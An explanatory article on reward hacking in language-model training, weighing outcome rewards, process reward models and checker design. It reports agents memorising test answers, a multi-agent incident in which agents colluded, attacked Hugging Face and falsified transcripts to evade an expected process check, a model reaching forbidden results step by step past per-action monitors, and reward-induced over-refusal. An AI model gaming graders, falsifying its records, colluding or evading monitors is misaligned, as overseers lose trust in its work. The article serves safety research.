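# Combining process and outcome rewards to make AI training harder to game

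## What process and outcome rewards are, and how rewards get gamed

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by giving its attempts at a task a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text, mainly to improve their performance in mathematics, programming and tasks that take many actions in a row. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to write or do next.

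What designers want from a policy is sound reasoning, working software or useful advice, and no instrument measures those directly. They settle for a score they can compute and let it stand in for the real aim. Such a score is a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, write the true objective for a prompt x and an output y as r\*(x, y) and the proxy as r̃(x, y), and they define the proxy gap as the difference:

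Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Training uses only r̃. If some outputs score well on r̃ and badly on r\*, training cannot steer the policy away from them, and strong optimisation tends to find them. In reward hacking, or gaming, the proxy rises while what it stands for fails to improve or gets worse. Some authors use the term only when it gets worse, and there are formal results on when a proxy can be gamed at all.

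The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) retells an example from Google DeepMind, in which researchers trained an agent to stack one block on another. The reward depended on the height of one part of the block to be stacked. The agent raised that part by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. As Exame points out, such behavior reflects a badly specified task or a gap in the evaluation, and doesn't imply a human intention to cheat.

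### One coding agent, two measures

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix an invoicing program that gets the total wrong whenever a customer has both a discount and a foreign currency. The company can score the agent's work in two ways. An outcome reward is based only on the final result. For example, the company can run the finished program on twenty invoices whose correct totals it knows, and give 1 if every total is right and 0 otherwise. A process reward is based on the steps the agent took. A reader, in this case a second language model, goes through the files the agent opened, the diagnosis it wrote and each edit it made, and marks every step as sound or unsound.

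To turn such scores into training, many developers now use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the method by which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the trainer compares each attempt with the others. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

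Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the invoice repair, which score 1, 1, 0 and 1 on the tests. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and the failing one has an advantage of −1.73. The trainer then makes the text of the passing attempts somewhat more likely and the text of the failing attempt much less likely, while limiting how far a single update can move the policy. DeepSeek used sixteen attempts per question.

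*VeriGate* (2026) identifies two weaknesses of GRPO when only the result earns a reward. Every step of an attempt receives the same advantage, so a mistake in a passing attempt gets as much credit as the insight that let the attempt pass. When all attempts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. GRPO can also use process rewards. In what *LLM Post-Training* (2025) calls process supervision, GRPO gives a reward at the end of each reasoning step. The figures below are invented and, for simplicity, average the reader's marks into one number per attempt.

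| Attempt | What the agent did | Tests | Reader | Advantage from tests | Advantage from reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repaired the calculation | 1 | 0.8 | +0.58 | +0.47 |
| B | Stored the twenty expected totals and returned them | 1 | 0.1 | +0.58 | −1.72 |
| C | Wrote a careful diagnosis and tidy edits; totals still wrong | 0 | 0.9 | −1.73 | +0.78 |
| D | Repaired the calculation and broke refunds along the way | 1 | 0.8 | +0.58 | +0.47 |

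Attempt B exploits a loophole in the tests. Training on the tests alone reinforces it just as strongly as the honest repair, but anyone who reads the edit can see that the code no longer calculates anything. Real agents do this too. In *SpecBench*, a benchmark of thirty large programming tasks, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs.

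*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) isolates the mechanism in a toy experiment. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called the verifier checks the model's answers to determine the reward. The model in this experiment must use a table to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, producing a string of twelve ones and twos. A deliberately weak verifier checks only the last pair. It never rejects a correct answer, so testing it only on correct answers would make it seem reliable. But it gives the same reward to all 1,024 strings that have the right last pair, and only one of them is correct.

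Attempt C is the reverse case. Training on the reader's marks alone reinforces C more than any other attempt in the group, because the agent opened the right files, reasoned plausibly and commented its edits well. But the totals are still wrong, so C fails the tests, and including them in the reward closes this loophole.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured how a flawed process score fails in training in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. The model's task was to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request by naming the features of the request that determine the decision. The policies are small enough for a program to list every minimal set of features that suffices for each decision, so the researchers could compute exactly how faithful an explanation was. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a weaker score, which measures only whether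 the cited features are enough to determine the decision and does not penalize extra ones. By the end of training, the weak score was 0.940, while true faithfulness had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight features when three determined the decision.

A result score would not have fixed that run, because the model was already giving the right decision nearly every time. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the decision, the reward reached its maximum almost at once and 137 of 150 training steps carried no learning signal, which is the zero-advantage problem. Training on the exact process score raised faithfulness to an average of 0.871 over two runs, so scoring the reasoning steps was worthwhile when the score was right. These results come from small models on one kind of task. The weak score did harm in all ten replication runs,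 but the amount of harm varied too much for the original figure to generalize.

Attempt D passes both measures. To fix the discount, the agent changed a rounding routine that the refund module also uses, and no test covers refunds. The reader judged the edits one at a time, and each was reasonable. Because A and D have identical scores, no rule for combining the two scores can tell them apart, and doing so would require a further measure.

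SpecBench suggests how common this may be in large programs. Each task has visible tests, which check features one at a time and which the agent can run as often as it likes. It also has held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which use the same features together without adding new requirements. Nearly every agent came close to full marks on the visible tests, but some did far worse on the held-out ones, and the gap widened with the size of the program. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points among tasks over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues count any such gap as reward hacking. That is defensible under a definition that ignores intent, but weaker models showed larger gaps, so the benchmark is probably also measuring inability to make the features work together. The agents were also using the tests to improve their programs, not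 to train the underlying model. Finally, the benchmark had no reader checking the agents' steps, so we can only infer that one would have missed the same faults. The inference is fair because, as Zhao and colleagues observe, the programs have become too large for any developer to review.

Every step a model takes can pass inspection even when the whole sequence should not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives direct evidence of this from the company's internal use of a model that works alone for long periods. OpenAI's controls examined individual actions, and the model sometimes reached a forbidden result through a series of actions that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the entire sequence.

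### Why gaming matters now

Current models game their scores often enough to matter, but the measured rate depends heavily on who measures it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, found much higher rates of 48.2% for an Astra model and 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6, according to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a second-hand Ukrainian news report. CheatBench plants a file with the finished answer in every task and does not expressly forbid the model to use it, so some of what it counts as cheating might be better described as poor judgement.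 Because the tests and model versions differ, the two sets of figures do not contradict each other, but neither gives a general rate of cheating.

The most serious known case happened in July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. The benchmark, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent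 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

Within hours the agents had a way to produce correct flags without any break-in, which would have passed a check of the outcome. Their written reasoning shows that they also expected a check of the process, in which a model would read the transcript and disqualify a flag obtained the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had built no such check. The agents still spent much of their effort on ways to make an illegitimate success look legitimate, including ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

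Expecting a process check kept the agents from simply handing in the flag, but it also gave them a reason to game the record of their steps. No such check existed, so it is unknown how well a real one would have worked. The incident also took place in an evaluation, not in training, and agents with impossible tasks had no honest way to pass.

In August 2026, Anthropic examined whether training on gameable tasks produces such behaviour. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude on the worst environments they could find, tasks with known loopholes that gave undeserved reward. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model hacked when placed in a simulation of the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack. On tasks that involved no hacking, benchmark or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused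 to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the open internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible.

In July 2026 OpenAI defined this kind of disposition, which it calls reward-seeking, as behaviour in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor in everyday use. Astral Codex Ten calls the Anthropic result potentially great news, because if it generalises, the damage from such training stays inside situations that look like tests. This is less reassuring for anyone who plans to rely on monitors, because monitors are graders too. The result also comes from one model that Anthropic built to misbehave. Exame stresses that the experiment ran in controlled environments and does not show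 that agents in ordinary use look for loopholes.

### Five views on what to reward

Researchers disagree about how to make rewards harder to game. Some would reward only results that a program can check. DeepSeek did this for reasoning tasks, arguing that learned judges of either results or steps can be gamed. Others would reward the steps, because a wrong method can produce a right answer and a single final score gives little information about where a long attempt went wrong. A middle position rewards good steps but gives the result priority, so that an attempt like C cannot gain by looking careful. Another approach uses many judges and many written criteria, in the hope that a trick that fools one will fail on the others. Still others would keep some measures out of the reward, as SpecBench does with its held-out tests, and use them only to check whether the rewarded scores still track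 quality.

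## The case for rewarding only a checked result

Supporters of this view argue that a policy has few ways to game an answer matcher. If the correct total is 412.50, a program that compares numbers accepts only 412.50, however well the policy argues for another figure. A learned judge gives the policy more to exploit, because its score can depend on tone and length as well as substance. A checking program also takes little compute and applies the same rule throughout training, while a learned judge may need retraining once the policy starts producing text unlike the judge's training examples.

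*DeepSeek-R1* is the main demonstration. The paper describes two models, and for the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek added two rule-based scores with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy score depends on whether the final answer matches a reference answer or, for code, whether the program passes its tests. The format score depends on whether the model puts its reasoning between the right tags. Neither score depends on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek also skipped the usual preliminary stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions, because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

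DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9% during training without scoring any of the model's reasoning steps. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" also became five to seven times as common in its reasoning. "Wait" was nearly absent early on but surged after training step 8,000 of 10,400. Word counts alone can't establish whether the model was checking its work.

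The checks need no GPU memory but do take time, so DeepSeek ran them alongside other work to hide the delay. The R1-Zero run took about 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and a learned scorer would have added to that cost. The reward model that DeepSeek later trained to judge helpfulness has the same architecture as the policy, and a scorer of that size would have to process every attempt. But checks on software engineering tasks take so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 improved only modestly there.

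### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs), which are trained to score each step of a solution. It lists them among its unsuccessful attempts.

One difficulty was deciding what counts as a step. A line of algebra may be an obvious step, but general reasoning has no such units. If the invoicing agent suspects the currency table, drops the idea, and comes back to it an hour later, the abandoned suspicion could be a wasted step or part of a good search. DeepSeek raises a related problem when it explains why it prefers GRPO to an older method that predicts the final reward from a partial response. Long reasoning often revises or contradicts what came earlier, so it is hard to predict from the first half of an attempt how it will end.

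Even with a definition of a step, somebody has to label steps as right or wrong. Human labelling doesn't scale, and DeepSeek warns that automatic labelling may not be good enough. A common automatic method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step, then labels the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that such labels are often worse than human ones. This is plausible, since a capable model can recover from a bad step and a weak one can make a mistake after a good step.

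DeepSeek's boldest claim is that a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the scorer to keep up takes computing power and complicates training. The paper offers less support for this than for the other two points. It cites earlier work on learned reward models but describes no run in which a policy gamed a PRM. It does document hacking of the helpfulness model, which scores finished answers. The reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second stage of reinforcement learning.

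That is evidence against learned judges, whether they score results or steps, but not against a step score that a program can compute exactly, such as the one Arunkumar and colleagues used for access-control explanations.

DeepSeek's overall verdict on PRMs is milder than the word "inevitably" suggests. It found them good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but thought the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. It adds that its own failure doesn't prove the approach unworkable. DeepSeek also rewarded more than results when training the final R1 model. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, and accepted slightly worse performance. This rewards the process, though crudely, since a program computes it by counting words. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek's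 working rule as of January 2025 was therefore closer to scoring only what a program can check than to scoring only the result.

### Learning long tasks from results alone

A theoretical argument also supports this view and addresses the worry that one score at the end of a long attempt contains too little information to learn from.

Suppose a task consists of 20 independent choices between a good and a bad option, the final score is the number of good choices, and the training data come from random attempts. Each good choice appears in half of the attempts, but all 20 appear together only about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A learner that had to see perfect attempts would need an impractical amount of data, and that amount would double with every added choice.

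Final scores alone are enough, even with far less data. We can find the better option at choice 7 by comparing the average final scores of attempts that took each option. The averages should differ by one point. The other 19 choices add noise, so a reliable comparison takes perhaps a few hundred attempts, whereas step scores would need only a handful.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the length of the task. The extra data needed may grow with, say, the square of the length, but not exponentially. They conclude that if training on steps does better in practice, the likely cause is the algorithms, not a lack of information in the outcomes.

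Coverage means, roughly, that the data contain enough examples of what a good policy would do in the situations it would meet. In its usual form the assumption puts a limit C on a ratio, for every situation s and action a:

(chance that a good policy reaches s and does a) / (chance that the data contain s and a) ≤ C

In the example C is 2, because a good policy always makes the good choice and the data contain it half of the time.

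This assumption is harder to satisfy for language models. In the standard formal description, which Yang and colleagues set out, the situation at any moment is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. If the 20 choices are sentences of a proof, the situation at the last sentence includes the 19 before it, so covering the last step means covering the whole attempt. C is then about a million again. The theorem still holds, but its assumption now requires so much data that it offers little reassurance about learning from either kind of score. Pretraining helps, because the model starts with a fair chance of writing good sentences, and many different wordings amount to the same step.

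Coverage also fails when a problem is so hard that the policy never produces a successful attempt. Every attempt then scores zero, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. This may have happened in DeepSeek's early trials, where models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME problems while much larger ones did. DeepSeek attributes the smaller models' failure to their capacity, which is consistent with a lack of coverage but doesn't establish it.

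Two further cautions apply even where coverage is good. First, a polynomial factor can be large. If it were the square of the length, a task of 100 steps would need 10,000 times as much data. Second, the theorem is about how much data learning takes, and assumes the reward is worth learning from. If the checker accepts bad work, a policy that learns more efficiently will only learn to produce bad work sooner.

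*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also proves that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward model, which is relevant to the shortage of step labels. A step's advantage is how much it changes the chance of eventual success, so a trainer who has a verifier, or who can restart the policy from any point, can score steps from outcomes. If 4 in 10 continuations of a half-finished invoice repair pass the tests, and 7 in 10 pass once the agent has opened the currency module, opening it has an advantage of +0.3. But the trainer has to estimate these chances from a limited number of continuations, so the step labels are again noisy, the problem that worried DeepSeek.

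### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A checker that tests only the answer can't distinguish a valid derivation from a lucky guess with an invented justification. Wang and colleagues argue that this encourages models to guess from superficial patterns, fabricate reasoning or misuse tools. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a question about a chart correctly but supports the answer with details that the chart doesn't contain.

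DeepSeek's own training data include 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a blind guess is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. In a group of sixteen attempts at a four-option question, guessing would produce about four correct answers, each with an advantage of +1.73. The training update would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before those answers.

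Defenders of result-only rewards can reply that training over thousands of questions should favour good reasoning over guessing, because a policy that guesses gets only a quarter of four-option questions right and one that reasons well gets more. Guessing is also much harder when the answer is a number or an expression, as in DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics problems. I see no flaw in this argument where the user only needs the answer.

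Rewarding only a checked result works less well when the reasoning itself is what's wanted. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine, and a proof has no final answer that could be checked instead of the argument. The case for it also assumes that the model can reason soundly about the questions it is given. When a question is too hard, guessing may be its best strategy.

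### When the checker pays for the wrong thing

The checker is itself a proxy, and a bad one can do serious damage. Yao and colleagues report that "outcome-only" rewards led to hacking in up to 48.1% of responses, but the reward behind that figure never checks whether an answer is correct.

The study used four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text as input. Each example pairs an image with a question, and the model must either answer or refuse. The researchers first trained the models on sample responses, then applied GRPO with several rewards. The outcome-only reward depends on whether the response contains phrases such as "I cannot" and on the example's label, with small adjustments for length and repetition.

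| Label of the example | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Yao and colleagues deliberately set these values to favour refusal. If a question is risky with probability p and otherwise benign, refusing earns on average 6p − 3(1 − p) = 9p − 3 more than answering, so refusing earns more when p exceeds one third. The ambiguous examples tilt the reward further towards refusal. On the training set that includes them, with 401 benign, 245 risky and 260 ambiguous examples, a policy that refused everything would earn about 0.72 per example before the small adjustments, and one that answered everything would earn about zero.

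A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged which responses were hacks, using the image, the question, the label and a reference response. Its instructions were to flag responses that ignored the question, refused unnecessarily, gave a stock refusal, were too cautious to be helpful, or tried to look safe at the expense of the task. Correct refusals of risky questions did not count as hacks. The researchers used no human annotators, so any bias in the judge model affects the measured hack rates.

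The 48.1% rate is for the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, on data that include ambiguous questions. Without those questions its rate was 42.6%, and the rate for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was 18.3%. The larger model still got worse by the judge's scores, which were lower for 54.9% of its responses than for the ones it gave before reinforcement learning. These results are good evidence that training on a badly designed outcome score can make a model worse, but they provide little evidence about how often a policy games an exact answer matcher.

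### Hardening the checker

The natural reply is to build a better checker, and Yao and colleagues tested one attempt. Their "answer-aware" reward gives credit for words that also occur in a reference answer, and it no longer favours refusing ambiguous questions. A third version adds a keyword check on evidence, which rewards the model for mentioning things that are in the image and penalises unsupported words. For data without ambiguous questions, the table shows the share of responses that the judge classified as hacks.

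| Model size (parameters) | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Answer-aware plus evidence keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The better reward cut hacking by between a quarter and a half. The experiment changed the reward for refusals and added the reference answer at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

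The last column supports the case for leaving weak extra signals out. A model can satisfy the keyword check by naming objects in the picture without using them to answer. The increases are small (with 320 test questions, 2.2 points is only about seven responses), but hacking rose at all four sizes. In a separate test on charts, the researchers had a large model judge whether the image supported the response, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They credit the more reliable verifier, but the task also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect as well as they suggest.

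The usual way to make a code checker harder to game is to hide the tests. That would have stopped attempt B in the invoicing example, which copied the expected totals. DeepSeek used hidden tests for its programming-contest problems. To prepare examples from 7,655 contest problems without public tests, it had a model write programs that generate test inputs. It used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then selected the tests that caught faulty submissions.

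The faulty submissions matter because correct ones alone can't show that a checker is too lax, as in the toy experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. DeepSeek doesn't report a comparison run with weaker tests, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Hidden tests won't catch attempt D unless somebody thinks to test refunds. And when hidden tests determine the reward, which SpecBench's held-out tests never did, each pass or fail gives the training process a little information about them. Over many updates, the policy may learn to exploit what the tests miss without ever reading them.

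Instructions are easier to add but a weaker safeguard. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text-based games and found that telling them to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not end it. The hacking rate also rose with task difficulty for most models and games. If the same holds in training, a checker has to be most reliable on hard problems, where honest successes are rarest.

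For many tasks nobody knows how to build such a checker. DeepSeek found that a language model can reliably compare a short answer with a reference answer, but that this doesn't carry over well to long-form writing, where correctness is partly a matter of taste. For tasks without a reliable signal, it used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It calls scaling up pure reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

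## The case for rewarding the steps

When nobody can write a checker for a result, a person may still be able to judge the steps taken to reach it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly before anyone had seen it do so, because they understood the plan and the parts. The research organisation Ought uses this example in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an early case for process rewards. Ought proposes breaking a long task into short pieces that each make sense on their own, and giving a model feedback on each piece. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, for example, a system could pin down the question, search for papers, discard unsuitable studies and summarise the rest. A person can judge each stage without knowing the answer. Ought wants to use AI this way for policy and for forecasts decades ahead, where outcome data are hard to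 get or don't exist.

Ought also argues that process feedback is safer. Suppose an AI system advises a company on trades and hiring. If the trainer rewards advice based on later profits, training reinforces whatever the system did before a good year, including a manoeuvre that nobody understood or would have approved. If a supervisor instead rewards advice that looks sound before the results are known, later profits don't reinforce the manoeuvre.

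*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to tampering, in which a system corrupts its own feedback. An assistant that earns reward for total user satisfaction could steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, an action may still change their preferences, but the higher ratings that come later don't add to that action's reward.

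The protection depends on supervisors who can recognise a good step. Uesato and colleagues point out that a program can optimise the layout of a computer chip by measuring its power consumption and area, but judging the steps of a layout takes detailed expert knowledge. Ought also concedes that developers will be strongly tempted to train on outcomes, because training a whole system on one metric will almost always improve that metric. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end outperformed the structured systems that came before them.

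Scoring each step can help a model learn from failed attempts. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so another failing mark for the whole attempt adds little information. Step scores show which steps were sound and where the attempt went wrong.

### Building a process reward model

An outcome reward model takes a question q and a whole solution x and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model estimates the probability that step t is correct, given the question and the earlier steps. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024):

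p = ORM(q, x)

pₜ = PRM([q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

Builders first have to split solutions into steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to write one step per line, which made the splitting trivial. For less orderly text, some researchers merge neighbouring lines or use the model's confidence to decide where a step ends, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

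Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering cases such as a valid but unhelpful step. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. This takes about as much work as marking whole solutions, because a person with no answer key has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

The cheaper method samples continuations. Suppose the question is: "Three items cost 40 each. The customer gets 10% off, and the shop adds 20% tax to the discounted price. What is the total?" The correct answer is 129.60. A model has written the four steps below, and the trainer asks it to finish the solution eight times from the end of each step. The counts are invented.

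| Step | What the model wrote | Continuations that reach 129.60 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 40 = 120 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| 2 | After the discount: 120 − 12 = 108 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| 3 | Tax: 20% of 120 = 24 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| 4 | Total: 108 + 24 = 132 | 0 of 8 | 0 |

The label drops sharply at step 3, where the model taxed the undiscounted price, so sampling can locate the mistake without a human reader. But the labels are rough. With eight continuations, the 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the difference between steps 1 and 2 isn't meaningful. In one continuation, the model noticed the error in step 3 and recovered from it, so step 3 counts as good if the trainer uses yes-or-no labels and accepts any step from which at least one continuation succeeds.

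These labels measure something different from a human's marks. The addition in step 4 is correct, but the step gets zero because the attempt can no longer succeed. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels for a step's value, meaning its expected contribution to the right answer, from labels for its correctness. Sampling measures value, so it derives the step score from outcomes, which matters a good deal for the safety argument.

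Sampling also takes a lot of compute. The four-line solution above needed 32 continuations. OmegaPRM, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduces the work with a binary search for the first error. It tests a step near the middle, then tests a later step if continuations can still succeed and an earlier one if they can't. In a solution of 16 steps, that takes about four tests instead of 16. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a step scorer from outcome labels alone and have it learn how to divide the credit among the steps.

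Once the steps are labelled, builders train a language model to predict the label at the end of each step. To rank whole solutions, they must combine the step scores into one number. Multiplying the scores gives the estimated probability that every step is right, while taking the minimum scores a solution by its weakest step. If the scores are 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.90, the product is 0.17 and the minimum is 0.20. The product penalises longer solutions, since five steps at 0.98 each give 0.90 and twenty give 0.67. In the main experiment of Lightman and colleagues, the choice hardly mattered. Using the product solved 78.2% of problems, and using the minimum solved 77.6%.

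### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a task in ordinary language. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For the outcome approach, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and then trained on those that reached the right answer, over several rounds. For the main process approach, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers also trained an outcome reward model and a process reward model, the latter on human labels for 1,560 solutions.

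They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often human raters found a mistake in the reasoning. At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

| Training | How the final solution was picked | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
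| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The model trained on final answers and the one trained on human solutions gave similar numbers of wrong answers, but the second made far fewer reasoning errors when its answers were right. One problem asked how many face masks a character uses in two days at six a day. The model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

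The gap in reasoning errors is large but uncertain. The rates in the first two rows are 7.9% and 4.8% for errors that both raters marked, and 31.7% and 18.0% for errors that either rater marked. The process approach in those rows is also imitation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding steps.

The last two rows come closer to doing so, and there the process reward model has no advantage. Uesato and colleagues explain this by pointing out that their outcome reward model, trained only on whether final answers were right, surprisingly agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Recognising a sound step is probably easier for a model than working out the answer internally. Uesato and colleagues warn that this agreement with step labels may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps usually spoil the answer. In other settings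 bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when manipulation raises reported satisfaction.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems and much more human feedback. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. To make the labels more useful, they mostly showed people solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so the model must have misrated at least one step in each.

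"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested each reward model by having it choose among many solutions to the same problem. The process reward model chose a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, with 1,860 solutions to choose from per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

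Those two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on smaller models. They labelled the same sets of solutions in three ways, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. The first method labelled each step, the second checked only the final answer, and the third passed a solution only if the large model accepted every step. Step labels produced the best scorer at every amount of data. The third method worked noticeably better than the second because it rejected right answers with bad reasoning, but it still did worse than step labels, so knowing where a solution goes wrong seems to help in its own right. Lightman and colleagues think scale explains why Uesato and colleagues saw no such advantage, as a little process feedback does about as well as a lot of outcome feedback.

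Supporters of process rewards often cite *Let's Verify Step by Step* first, but its scorer only ranked finished solutions. The model that wrote them never trained on the scores, so it could not learn to game them. Choosing the best of many solutions can still exploit a scorer's errors to some extent, because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to score well. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse as the pool grew, while the process reward model did not. The process reward model still made mistakes, such as accepting a step in a puzzle about swapping coloured balls that counted five favourable cases when there were ten.

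### Shortcuts and sound reasons

Later work supports process reward models more clearly for selecting solutions than for training. Liu and colleagues conclude from the literature that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at choosing or searching among solutions when reliable step scores are available. In reinforcement learning, outcome rewards can do better. Process reward models give noisier scores, perhaps because there are too few step labels, and this noise may lead to severe reward hacking. This agrees with DeepSeek's experience.

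*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that rewarding sound reasoning during reinforcement learning made miracle steps 71% less common than outcome-only training did. A miracle step is a sudden jump to the correct answer without a derivation that supports it, which the paper links to memorised answers. A reward model compared the whole solution with a rubric written for that problem and penalised logical flaws. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was correct and soundly reasoned rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, though the paper found improvements on four benchmarks. Because the reward covers the whole solution, the result supports judging the reasoning but not necessarily scoring it one step at a time.

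*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, ACL 2026) gives a mathematical reason why process rewards should discourage shortcuts, which are simple patterns that link a question to its answer without the reasoning in between. The proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. A process reward model requires each step to be informative by this measure, and a simple shortcut can't meet that requirement at every step. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' summary of the research, *New Frameworks Improve Large Language Model Reasoning Reliability* (2026), adds that more training data alone does not remove the problem.

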